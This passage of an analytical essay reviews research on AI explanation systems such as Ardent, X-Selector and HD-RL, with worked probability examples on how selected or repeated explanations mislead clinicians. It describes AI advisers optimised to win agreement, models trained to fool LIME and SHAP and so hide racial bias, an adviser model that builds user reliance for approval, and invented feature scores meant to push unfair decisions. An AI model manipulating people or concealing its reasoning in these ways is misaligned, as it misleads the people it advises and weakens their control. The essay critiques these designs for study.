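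Ardent keeps a large number of such guesses, which Chan and colleagues call particles, and the whole procedure is known as a particle filter. An exact calculation would be easy if people rated every explanation, but it isn't feasible when Ardent sees only the final action. Left alone, the filter would soon put nearly all its weight on a handful of guesses. So after each interaction Ardent draws a new set, favouring the guesses that fitted best, pulls each one towards the average and adds random noise:

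centre of new guess = *α* × old guess + (1 − *α*) × average guess

variance of noise = (1 − *α*²) × variance of the old guesses

Pulling the guesses together multiplies their variance by *α*², where *α* is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise adds back exactly the variance this removes, so the guesses stay varied without drifting apart. Hospitals with logs from an earlier system could use those logs to form Ardent's starting guesses.

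### The simulated clinician

Chan and colleagues first tried Ardent on a simulated clinician with two groups of patients. Patients in one group are usually healthy and need no treatment, while those in the other need it. The clinician is good at recognising the healthy group but can only guess about the others, and the machine has the opposite strengths.

| Who decides | Accuracy, patients who need no treatment | Accuracy, patients who need treatment |
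|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 90% | 50% |
| Machine alone | 50% | 90% |
| Clinician with a random explanation | 90% | 75% |
| Clinician with the most convincing explanation | 90% | 95% |
| Clinician with Ardent | 90% | 75%, rising to 95% |

With Ardent, the simulated clinician keeps her 90% accuracy on the healthy group and reaches 95% on the other, which is better than she or the machine achieves alone. This is about what ideal cooperation would produce. If she kept every right answer and gave up a wrong one whenever the machine was right, she would score 50% + (90% × 50%) = 95%. Ardent reaches this level after few interactions and for a wide range of values of *α*.

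The result for the healthy group follows from an assumption. Chan and colleagues specified that the clinician "cannot be persuaded of anything" about these patients, so every explanation has a propensity of 1 and leaves her beliefs unchanged. The machine is wrong about half of this group, and Ardent argues as hard for its wrong recommendations as for its right ones, but its arguments have no effect on her. The steady 90% is therefore not evidence of whether explanations protect people from bad advice.

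In the other group, only one explanation has any effect, and it can only persuade the clinician to treat, which is always right for these patients. So no explanation in the simulation could persuade her to make a mistake, and a correctness reward would have favoured the same explanation as the agreement reward did. The simulation would have been a harder test if explanations could also have persuaded her wrongly.

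The simulation shows that Ardent can find the persuasive explanation from final decisions alone. In a larger version with three kinds of case and four possible actions, Ardent learned more slowly but still quickly overtook random explanations. It needed about 1,000 particles to beat them reliably.

### The user study

Chan and colleagues then recruited 32 volunteers from their own institution to identify blurry pictures. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten categories such as frogs, cats and trucks. Modern models do well on the collection as a whole, so the researchers picked 70 images, a high proportion of which people find hard or models often get wrong, and this made disagreement common.

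For each image, participants chose a category and then saw the model's prediction. They could click through explanations for as long as they remained unconvinced, and could change their answer before moving on. Five explainers were available. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are feature attribution methods. A nearest-neighbour search shows the training image that the model represents as closest to this one, and SimplEx shows several training images that together approximate it. Occlusion maps show the smallest area that would change the prediction if covered. Chan and colleagues illustrate the interface with someone who took an image for a ginger cat, saw that its nearest neighbour was a frog, and began to think the model might be right that it was a frog.

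The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three arms. People in one arm saw explanations in the order Ardent chose, and those in another saw them in random order. The rest saw only one type of explanation, which they had picked as their favourite after seeing an example of each.

| Condition | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.5% ± 6.2 |
| Model alone | 50.0% |
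| Explanations in random order | 76.1% ± 3.8 |
| Favourite explanation only | 75.7% ± 4.0 |
| Explanations chosen by Ardent | 83.4% ± 5.0 |

Chan and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). People who had chosen their own favourite did no better than people who got explanations in random order, which supports learning from behaviour rather than from stated preferences. Participants with Ardent also viewed 31.4% fewer explanations.

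### What the results say about the safeguard

The strongest point in the channel's favour is that people's scores went up by 11 points with Ardent, even though Ardent's objective was agreement and the model was wrong about 35 of the 70 images. People did much better than the model on their own, so simply making them copy it would have pulled their scores down towards 50%.

Participants must have resisted a lot of bad advice. Their accuracy of 83.4% means about 58 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Even if all 12 errors came from accepting wrong predictions, the average participant rejected at least 23 of the model's 35 wrong predictions.

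This could have happened just as Chan and colleagues hoped. Ardent can change the order of the explanations but not their content, and a participant can compare two pictures by eye. If the model mistakes a cat for a frog, the nearest neighbour will probably be a frog, but it may look nothing like the cat in the test image. Patients are harder to compare, because a clinician looking at two earlier patients with similar blood results can't tell at a glance whether the similarity matters.

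We can't tell from accuracy alone how often Ardent did harm. The average participant got about 51 images right at first and 58 with Ardent. This gain could come from correcting seven mistakes and giving up no right answers, or from correcting seventeen and giving up ten. Chan and colleagues don't report how often participants abandoned a right answer, which is the figure that matters most for manipulation. In a hospital, ten abandoned right answers would mean ten patients whom the clinician would have treated correctly without the software.

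The study also doesn't test the restriction to explanations, because everyone in the experiment used explanations and there was no comparison with a system free to argue in other ways. No group saw the model's prediction by itself, so some of the improvement over people's first answers may have come from getting a second opinion or from looking at a blurry picture twice. The comparison between Ardent and random order avoids that problem, and shows that the choice of explanations made a difference of about seven points.

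That comparison is based on only 32 people in three arms, probably ten or eleven in each, although Chan and colleagues don't give the sizes. They calculated the 72.5% accuracy of people alone from the first answers in all three arms together, so the people who got Ardent may have been better or worse than that to begin with. Participants also had nothing at stake if they misclassified an image. The information sheet described the study as being about how machine learning methods affect image classification, and it didn't mention that software might choose explanations to win their agreement.

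The drop in explanations viewed is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues present it as a gain in efficiency, because Ardent shows the most useful explanations first and people can skip the rest. They note that people in the random arm also viewed fewer explanations over time, probably because they were tired. But Ardent ranks explanations by how well they support the model's answer. If one of the five would expose a bad prediction, Ardent will tend to put it last, and a participant who finds the first explanation convincing will stop before reaching it. People would then view fewer explanations because they had seen less of the evidence against the model.

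Here the design conflicts with Chan and colleagues' reasons for it. They want explanations to reveal nonsensical predictions, and they criticise commercial recommender systems for trying to persuade people to accept whatever the model prefers, which they call highly undesirable when people have something to add. Yet in Ardent's training, it counts as a success when someone accepts a nonsensical prediction and as a failure when someone recognises it as nonsense and rejects it. Any protection against such predictions therefore has to come from the explainers and the person.

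### When the advice is unreliable

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, tested X-Selector, a system similar to Ardent, with both a good model and a bad one. Participants started with three million yen and traded shares in a Japanese company for 60 simulated days. The model forecast whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. Each day, X-Selector predicted how a participant would trade after seeing each of the 512 possible combinations of nine explanations. It then showed the combination predicted to bring the trade closest to the one the AI rated best.

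When the forecasts were right 75% of the time, X-Selector brought people's trades closer to the AI's. People using X-Selector generally made more money than those who saw all nine explanations or only the explanations for the most likely forecast. When the forecasts were right 33% of the time, no better than chance, X-Selector no longer brought people's trades closer to the AI's, which suggests that they noticed how poor the forecasts were. They still did worse than people who saw all nine explanations. The full set includes reasons to doubt the forecast, which are most useful when the forecast is bad.

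These results come from two stretches of one company's share price, with 39 people in one and 35 in the other. X-Selector also had more freedom than an explanation-only channel should allow. Three of its nine explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the price chart had influenced the forecasting model. The other six were sentences by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V used the same chart to write two sentences supporting each possible forecast, including those the forecasting model rated unlikely. X-Selector also never showed participants which trade it was steering them towards. Fukuchi and Yamada withheld the target to protect people's autonomy, but on Susser and colleagues' account, hiding it makes manipulation more likely.

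People also differ in how they respond to this kind of steering. Fukuchi and Yamada analysed the trades of the 51 people who had used the robot and found that 16 followed the AI closely and earned the most. Another 11 traded against its suggestions at first and did badly. Ardent might help here because it makes separate estimates for each person, so it would stop leading with explanations that put someone off. But the AI in the robot experiment traded well throughout, and Fukuchi and Yamada say they still need to test whether people can escape the influence of an unreliable one.

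*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separate figures for right and wrong advice, which Ardent's user study does not. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised how often people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The researchers found no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice, but they caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. People may just have become a little more likely to follow all advice, and an experiment can easily miss a small increase in following wrong advice.

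### Rewarding correct decisions instead

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried a correctness reward. They criticise X-Selector and Li and Yin's method for steering people to a chosen decision without improving their understanding of the task. In their own system, HD-RL, people try to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post. A language model writes them hints about what to look for but never gives a verdict.

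Shu and colleagues began by collecting 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time with ordinary AI-written hints. They used these judgements to train a small network that predicts how people will judge a given post after reading a given hint. The language model then practised writing hints and received this reward for each:

reward = max(1 + log *p*, −5)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that a reader of the hint will give the correct answer. A hint that makes the correct answer certain scores 1, one that leaves readers guessing scores about 0.3, and one that misleads nine readers in ten scores about −1.3, so misleading people lowers the model's score considerably.

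In an experiment with 693 people, those who read HD-RL's hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The figure was 55.1% for the best alternative, a version trained on an AI's imitation of human judgements. For hints trained to score well with an AI judge, it was 51.0%, about as good as tossing a coin.

A correctness reward doesn't guarantee that people will understand more. Shu and colleagues discuss a post whose writer is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint can describe that phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. A language model that has guessed the answer could learn to pass on its guess through its choice of words, and readers would then be exactly as accurate as the model. Ardent can't do this because it doesn't write the explanations it shows.

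Ardent could use the same kind of reward and keep that restriction. It would have to learn separately how each person responds to an explainer when the model is right and when it is wrong, so its log would have to record which action was right. Shu and colleagues knew the right answer for every post because they took the human-written posts from before the release of ChatGPT and generated the others themselves. A hospital would have to follow up its patients to find out which action was right.

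## Can accurate explanations still mislead?

Limiting a system to explanations stops it from inventing arguments, but accurate explanations can still make a clinician more confident than they warrant. She might misread one, not realise how the layer selected it, or count the same evidence several times. Explanations can also be inaccurate, because explainers can misdescribe the model. The numbers in the worked examples about this clinician are illustrative and were not measured.

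### Misreading

Suppose the clinician is 90% sure that a patient needs no treatment, but the model recommends treatment. The layer shows her an explanation that she thinks is ten times as likely to appear if the patient needs treatment than if not. This raises her odds that the patient needs treatment from 1:9 to 10:9, or from 10% to 53%.

Suppose also that she is wrong about the explanation, and it is equally likely to appear whether or not a patient needs treatment. It then carries no information about whether this patient needs treatment, and the warranted belief is still 10%. The explanation may nevertheless be entirely true. For example, the model might really have relied on the white cell count. But if it relies on that count for everyone it recommends treating, whether or not they need it, knowing this doesn't help her judge whether this recommendation is right.

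A system rewarded for her agreement does better by showing her this explanation. If she acts in proportion to her belief, as Chan and colleagues assume, she will accept the recommendation 53% of the time with the explanation and 10% without it, so the log will contain about five times as many successes.

The factor of ten comes from Chan and colleagues' simulation, where it applied only to patients who usually need treatment. Suppose the explanation were just as persuasive about the healthy group, and the layer showed it whenever the machine recommended treatment. The machine is wrong about half of the healthy group. For that half, the clinician's accuracy would fall from 90% to 47%, which would lower her accuracy for the whole group to about 69%. If the two groups were the same size, she would still be right more often overall than she is alone (82% against 70%), but she would treat 31%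 of the healthy patients instead of 10%.

The clinician may overrate some explanations and underrate others, but a layer trained on agreement will favour the ones she overrates. Her errors might roughly cancel out if the layer chose explanations at random instead.

Misreading an explanation can also correct an earlier mistake. If the evidence had warranted 53% all along and the clinician's 10% was overconfident, the explanation would bring her to the right belief for the wrong reason. The inflated confidence figures that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested helped people in much the same way. But the same explanation would raise her estimate just as much if her 10% were correct.

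The clinician might also learn from experience that explanations of this kind mean little, but only if she finds out when she was wrong. That is difficult when her mistake was to treat someone who didn't need treatment. A patient with a virus who takes antibiotics will usually get better anyway, and she may conclude that the drugs worked.

### Selecting the most convincing explanation

Suppose the clinician reads every explanation correctly, and five explainers each explain the same recommendation. Each explanation has a 60% chance of convincing her if the recommendation is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong, independently of the others. If the layer shows her one at random and it convinces her, her odds that the recommendation is right should double, because 60% is twice 30%.

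If the layer shows her the most convincing of the five, she will nearly always be convinced. The chance that at least one of the five convinces her is 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% if the recommendation is right and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% if it is wrong. The first figure is only 1.19 times the second, so knowing that the best of five is convincing should barely change her mind.

| What the clinician learns | Her odds should change by a factor of | Warranted belief, starting from 10% |
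|---|---|---|
| One explanation, picked at random, is convincing | 2 | 18% |
| The best of five is convincing | 1.19 | 12% |
| Exactly three of the five are convincing | 2.61 | 22% |
| Exactly two of the five are convincing | 0.75 | 8% |
| None of the five is convincing | 0.06 | 0.7% |

The clinician sees the same screen in the first two rows. If she treats a selected explanation as a random one, she will put the probability at 18% when only 12% is warranted. The gap is wider if she starts out undecided, at 50%, since she would then go to 67% instead of 54%. Selection also lets the layer show a convincing explanation for 83% of wrong recommendations instead of 30%.

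How far this applies to Ardent depends on how finely it distinguishes cases, because it chooses among explainers without inspecting their output. If it always leads with similar past patients, the clinician sees whatever patients the explainer finds, convincing or not, and she would be right to double her odds. X-Selector is closer to showing the best of five, because it predicted how each day's explanations would affect a trader before choosing among them.

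Ardent also doesn't hide any explanations, so a clinician who looked at all five could correct for the order. If only two convinced her, she would be slightly less confident than when she began. But she may stop as soon as one convinces her.

The clinician can stop early and still update her odds correctly. Suppose the order is random, two explanations fail to convince her, and the third succeeds. Each failure should multiply her odds by 0.4/0.7, so after all three her odds should be about 0.65 times what they were. She will misjudge the odds if she forgets the failures, or if the layer has arranged for the success to come first and she doesn't know it.

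### When sceptical readers can undo selection

Economists have studied a similar problem, called verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't falsify it. In 1981 Paul Milgrom showed that withholding may gain the sender nothing. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are, and buyers assume the worst about any product without proof. The seller with the best product will prove its quality. The seller with the next best will then do the same to avoid being taken for one of the rest, and so on until only the worst product comes without proof.

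The clinician could be equally sceptical and treat any explanation that the layer withholds as unconvincing. Seeing one convincing explanation out of five would then multiply her odds that the recommendation is right by about 0.21. The layer would have to show her at least three convincing explanations to raise her belief in the recommendation, so it would gain nothing by withholding convincing ones.

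This rule works only if she knows how many explanations exist, that the layer is trained to get her to agree, and that it could easily have shown her the others. If an explainer sometimes fails to run, she can't be sure that a missing explanation was withheld, which makes it easier for the layer to withhold one. The rule also goes too far when applied to explanations she chose not to open. The layer didn't withhold those, so she shouldn't assume that they were all bad.

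A busy clinician may have time for only two explanations. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein have analysed listeners who can check only part of what a speaker knows. In an example like theirs, five facts about a patient each point for or against treatment, and treatment is right if at least three point towards it. All 32 combinations are equally likely. A speaker who always wants treatment has time to prove two facts. If any two favourable facts persuade the clinician, she will be wrong in the 10 combinations with exactly two favourable facts, because the speaker can prove both.

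She can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring both favourable facts to come from the same group before she treats. Whenever three or more facts favour treatment, at least one group contains two of them, so she never refuses treatment wrongly. She treats wrongly in only 4 of the 32 combinations. But she has to settle on the rule in advance and know what the speaker had to choose from. A clinician who knows neither how many explainers there are nor how the layer ranks them can't devise such a rule.

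### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the clinician starts at 10% and sees five explanations that each double her odds. If the explanations are independent, her odds rise by a factor of 32 and her belief reaches 78%. If all five repeat one piece of information, her odds should only double, and her belief should reach 18%.

Chan and colleagues anticipated some of this and chose different kinds of explainers so that the explanations wouldn't all give essentially the same information. But two of Ardent's five explainers score the parts of an image, and another two show similar training images. If each pair repeated a single piece of information, the five explanations would provide only three pieces, and the warranted belief would be 47%.

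Even very different explanations of a prediction describe the same model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the prediction is right. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the feature scores, the similar patients and the counterfactual will all reflect the wrong blood count.

The layer may also show the clinician evidence she has already counted. She has read the blood results, so her estimate of 10% takes the high white cell count into account. A feature attribution that highlights the count shows her that the model gave it a lot of weight, which may be worth knowing if the model has learned from thousands of patients, but the count itself is not new evidence.

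If the clinician notices a repeat and ignores it, Ardent will learn that it adds little and move it down the order. If she doesn't notice, the agreement reward encourages repetition, because each near-duplicate makes her more likely to agree.

### Explainers that disagree

A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the model's output. Post-hoc explainers don't guarantee this, because they estimate how a model works from its inputs and outputs or from limited calculations on its internals. Different explainers often give different accounts of the same output, which suggests that some of those accounts are unfaithful.

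For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly use explainers. Twenty-one said they had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. One recalled an explanation in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted towards granting it.

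The researchers then compared six feature attribution methods on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. Their simplest measure takes the *k* features that each method scores highest and counts the overlap:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

Stricter measures also require a shared feature to have the same rank in both lists, the same sign (for or against the output), or both. On news articles, where the features were words and *k* was 11, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 when the rank had to match. On the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was higher there, but this means little because each defendant had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

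How closely explanation methods agreed on photographs depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both test a model by altering its input, ranked large patches of an image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored individual pixels, was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input, a simpler method, in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal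 rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and 36% had no way to decide.

When explainers disagree, a persuasive layer has more explanations to choose from. If one explainer indicates that a patient's age counted towards treatment and another that it counted against, the layer can lead with whichever the clinician finds more plausible. It gets the same reward for her agreement whether or not the explanation is faithful.

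Two explainers can also give different scores without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. One might measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the white cell count, while another compares this patient's count with an average patient's. The clinician would need to know what each explainer measures, and a list of scores doesn't show that.

The 2023 paper *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes a more practical response, treating disagreement between explainers as something developers can control when they train the model. Reducing it would leave the layer with fewer conflicting explanations to choose from. But two explainers can agree and both be wrong, and the more they agree, the less a second explanation adds to the first.

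### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

For images, feature attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that mattered to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing these maps by replacing the model's parameters with random numbers. The parameters hold what the model has learned, so replacing them should change any map that describes how the model works.

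They illustrate this with a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. An explanation based on gradients (how much the output changes when each input changes slightly) consists of *w*₁ and *w*₂, so changing these parameters changes the explanation. For a neural network, the researchers randomise either one layer at a time or progressively more of the network, and compare the maps before and after. A second test trains the model on data with shuffled labels, so that there is no real relationship between inputs and labels to learn, and checks whether its maps differ from those of a properly trained model.

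According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, didn't depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Such a map may neatly outline the animal in a photograph, but so can software that only detects edges. Somebody who disagreed with the model about a blurry photograph could find the outline convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model's decision.

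*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the randomisation test because its results depend on the images used. The paper's experiments used pictures containing more than one object and models trained to respond to only one of them, which made it clearer what a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed these modified checks, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either. The paper also points out that in general nobody knows what the correct map is.

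Passing the test shows only that a map depends in some way on the model's parameters. A method that turned the parameters into meaningless coloured dots would pass, so a map that passes may still misdescribe the model.

Researchers have more recently tried to build models that are easier to explain. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier designed so that its output can be traced to patches of the image. When the researchers randomised its parameters, the saliency maps changed a great deal, as they should. This is encouraging, but the developers were testing their own model, and a hospital would have to adopt a model of this kind to benefit.

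### Limits of feature attribution

Even a correctly calculated score may not answer the clinician's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a baseline set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

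Suppose two models use only the white cell count to estimate the chance of bacterial infection. Both give 20% for a reference patient with a normal count and 80% for the clinician's patient. In one model, the output keeps rising as the count rises. In the other, it peaks just below this patient's count and then falls. A complete method has to give the count a score of 60 points in both models, because the count is the only feature that can account for the difference. The clinician therefore can't tell from the score whether a slightly lower count would have lowered or raised the output.

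The general theorem covers any question about how a model behaves when one feature changes near a given case. It concerns tests that use only the scores to decide between two possible answers:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each of the two answers when it is true, each measured for the model where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and no test based on these scores can achieve a better trade-off between them than guessing. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the possible models include simple functions made of straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

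This is a worst-case result and may not hold for the model in a particular hospital, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a very simple family of one-feature models, they proved that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether users could tell from the scores which direction to change a feature in and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

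One of the image sets was CIFAR-10, which also supplied the pictures for Ardent's user study, and Integrated Gradients was one of Ardent's explainers. But Ardent's participants probably looked at whole highlighted areas rather than the individual pixels Bilodeau and colleagues asked about, so the highlights may still have helped them somewhat.

Researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took a SHAP-style score near zero to mean that a rule made no difference to patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues, who cite the study, prove that a zero score doesn't establish this, even if the score is calculated correctly.

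Their positive suggestion is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. To check whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can vary the feature and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change too abruptly, *n* runs never raise a false alarm and detect real sensitivity with probability

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

where *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* is how far the feature may move, and *L* is the steepest rate at which the output can change. With *L* = 1, an output change of 1% and a feature change of 5%, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and checking ten together takes roughly 20,000 runs. Still, an explanation-only channel could show a clinician the model's output at several different white cell counts, which would answer her question better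 than a score.

### Hiding bias from explainers

The failures above are unintentional, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also cause them on purpose. Both methods explain a model's decision by testing the model on altered versions of the case, many of which look nothing like real cases. A dishonest developer can train software to recognise these artificial cases, then apply a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to everything else. As a result, the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule.

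Slack and colleagues' tests included the records behind COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A judge who saw only the explanations could conclude that a system had ignored race even though race had decided the outcome.

An explanation-only layer such as Ardent can't carry out this attack because it doesn't control the model. But if developers also used the agreement reward to train the model, training could favour models whose explanations sound good, even without a dishonest developer.

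*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence meant to stop this attack on both LIME and SHAP, using the same COMPAS records. Such a defence can restore the explanations LIME and SHAP would have produced for a model not designed to fool them, but it can't make those explanations more informative.

### Reliance that grows with use

A clinician might work with the same system for years, and each consultation may change how readily she follows its advice in the next. Oberman (2026) models this mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The adviser in the model can only send messages, which the person is always free to ignore. Oberman examines when an adviser that earns approval will gain by making the person more reliant on it.

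The model tracks *ε*, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

next state ~ (1 − *ε*) × the person's own course + *ε* × the course the message directs

Reliance then changes:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − *ε* slows growth as reliance approaches 100%. With *η* = 0.1 and no fading, reliance rises from zero to 10% after one such message and to 19% after two.

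In each round the adviser either answers as helpfully as it can, which builds no reliance, or sends a message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful. Its reward is the person's approval:

reward = *q* + *αε*

The quality of the message earns *q*, which is lower by *c* for the message that builds reliance. The term *αε* reflects an assumption that people who rely on an adviser more will also rate the same answer more highly. Building reliance is thus an investment, which costs *c* now and brings in a little extra approval in every later round. It pays when

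*γαη*(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *γ*(1 − *δ*)) > *c*

where *γ* is the adviser's patience, meaning how much it values the next round's reward compared with this one's. Starting from no reliance, the investment pays if *γ* is greater than *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*)). A less patient adviser simply answers. If reliance doesn't fade, a more patient one builds it up at the start and stops when *ε* reaches 1 − *c*(1 − *γ*)/(*αηγ*), since by then there is too little left to gain.

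Oberman's main example sets *α* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *η* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.95, with no fading. If the person's reliance returns to zero after every 15 rounds, the adviser's best policy is never to build it, because a reliance-building message in the first round would gain about 0.097 in later approval and lose 0.1. With 16-round sessions, the gain rises to about 0.102, and the best policy changes to building reliance. If the sessions never end, the adviser will spend its first 64 rounds building reliance, until the person follows it about 47% of the time.

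No single message in this process has to look harmful. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, so a check on how far each message changes behaviour would miss the growing reliance. A check before deployment would find that the person doesn't yet rely on the adviser. Oberman proves that such a one-off check can't limit how much control the person eventually loses, unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last.

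Oberman measures control by what a person can still secure if the adviser turns against them. In the example, someone who follows the advice 47% of the time can be sure of only 53% of what they could achieve alone. That holds even if the adviser is benevolent and the person has so far lost nothing. A hospital might reasonably accept this loss of control if the model is much better than its clinicians, but it would then depend on the model staying better.

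The model is theoretical. Oberman doesn't estimate *α*, *η* or *δ* from human data, so the difference between 15 and 16 rounds shows only that the length of a relationship can matter. The results about lost control also assume that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, which isn't true of Ardent because it doesn't choose the recommendation.

Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that traffic is ahead and takes a third route. Explanations are supposed to encourage this. A clinician who studies the reasons and reaches her own conclusion isn't following the advice in Oberman's sense, even if she agrees with it. The model fits her better if she stops reading the explanations and treats their presence as a sign that the recommendation is sound.

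An agreement reward would favour reliance even without the assumption about approval. Suppose a clinician agrees with the model in a share *p* of cases when she uses her own judgement. If she also follows it automatically in a share *ε* of all cases, her total agreement is *p* + (1 − *p*)*ε*, which rises with *ε*. Ardent would not plan to exploit this, because it treats a person's responses to explanations as fixed and seeks agreement only in the current consultation. In Oberman's terms, it has no patience. But if convincing explanations happen to make people more reliant, her reliance will grow anyway, and Ardent's log will record the increase as an improvement in its explanations.

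## What happens when explanations are optimised to move people?

Ardent can choose which explanation to lead with, but it can't alter one. Other researchers have dropped this restriction and measured how far people's decisions move. Some invented the explanations outright, while others started from real ones and hid parts, stressed parts or mixed in reasons the user already believed. Much of this work uses structured explanations, such as feature scores and highlighted words, which leave less room for rhetoric than free text does.

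### Inventing feature scores

Li and Yin asked whether someone with no access to a model could change people's decisions just by altering the feature scores shown beside its recommendations. They cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who had already used handmade changes, such as hiding sensitive features, to mislead people into trusting a model. Li and Yin would instead use software to find the changes.

In four yes-or-no tasks, participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For the first two, they saw seven or eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation or past crimes. Each time, an AI recommended an answer, and scores indicated how much each fact or word had supposedly contributed to it.

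The first step was to learn how people respond, so 272 people did 15 tasks each, with scores from LIME, from SHAP, or from one of these with some scores randomly blanked out or enlarged. A small neural network then learned to predict their decisions from the case, the recommendation, the scores, and each feature multiplied by its score. The last input accounts for the possibility that people pay more attention to features with high scores. On text bias, the network predicted only 65% of decisions correctly, where a coin toss would get 50%.

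The second step was to work backwards from a decision. For each case, Li and Yin set a target, meaning the decision they wanted the participant to make, and filled in the scores with random numbers between −1 and 1. They then used gradient descent, which works out how a slight change to each score would affect the network's prediction, moves every score a little in the direction that makes the target more likely, and repeats. It tries to minimise:

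loss = −log(predicted probability of the target decision) + 0.01 × penalty

The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the first term falls below 0.1, which means the network gives the target a probability of about 90%. The researchers ran the search five times for each case and showed participants the average.

The only constraint on the scores was the penalty, which is 1 if they add up to a total against the AI's recommendation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns over $50,000, and the target is for the participant to disagree. The scores have to favour a high income overall while making that prediction hard to believe, perhaps by giving most of the credit to her marital status. As printed, the penalty may not keep the total in favour of the recommendation, because it jumps from 0 to 1 with no slope for gradient descent to follow. The researchers may have enforced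 the rule in some other way.

New participants then each did 15 tasks with SHAP scores, LIME scores or altered scores. The altered scores were either adversarial, designed to make participants' decisions less fair, or benign, designed to make them more accurate.

| Task | AI's accuracy | People in the network's training data | Group with SHAP | Group with LIME | Group with adversarial scores | Group with benign scores |
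|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 86 | 65 | 82 | 77 |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 89 | 71 | 92 | 84 |
| Text bias | 79% | 72 | 60 | 59 | 71 | 69 |
| Toxicity | 86% | 42 | 88 | 85 | 65 | 46 |

The adversarial targets depended only on which group a case belonged to. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing error rates between the two groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a defendant whom the participant wrongly expects to reoffend. If participants made this mistake about 30% of black defendants and 20% of white ones, the gap would be 10 points. Li and Yin also measured the gap in false negatives, such as defendants who reoffend when the participant expected them not to.

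| Task | Adversarial targets | Fairness with adversarial scores | Accuracy with benign scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men earn over $50,000, women don't | Worse on false positives (*p* < 0.05) | Higher |
| Reoffending | Black defendants will reoffend, white defendants won't | Worse on false positives (*p* < 0.05) | Higher |
| Text bias | Text that leans Democratic is biased, text that leans Republican isn't | Worse on false negatives (*p* < 0.01) | Higher |
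| Toxicity | Text about white victims is toxic, text about black victims isn't | Marginally worse on false positives (*p* < 0.1) | No significant change |

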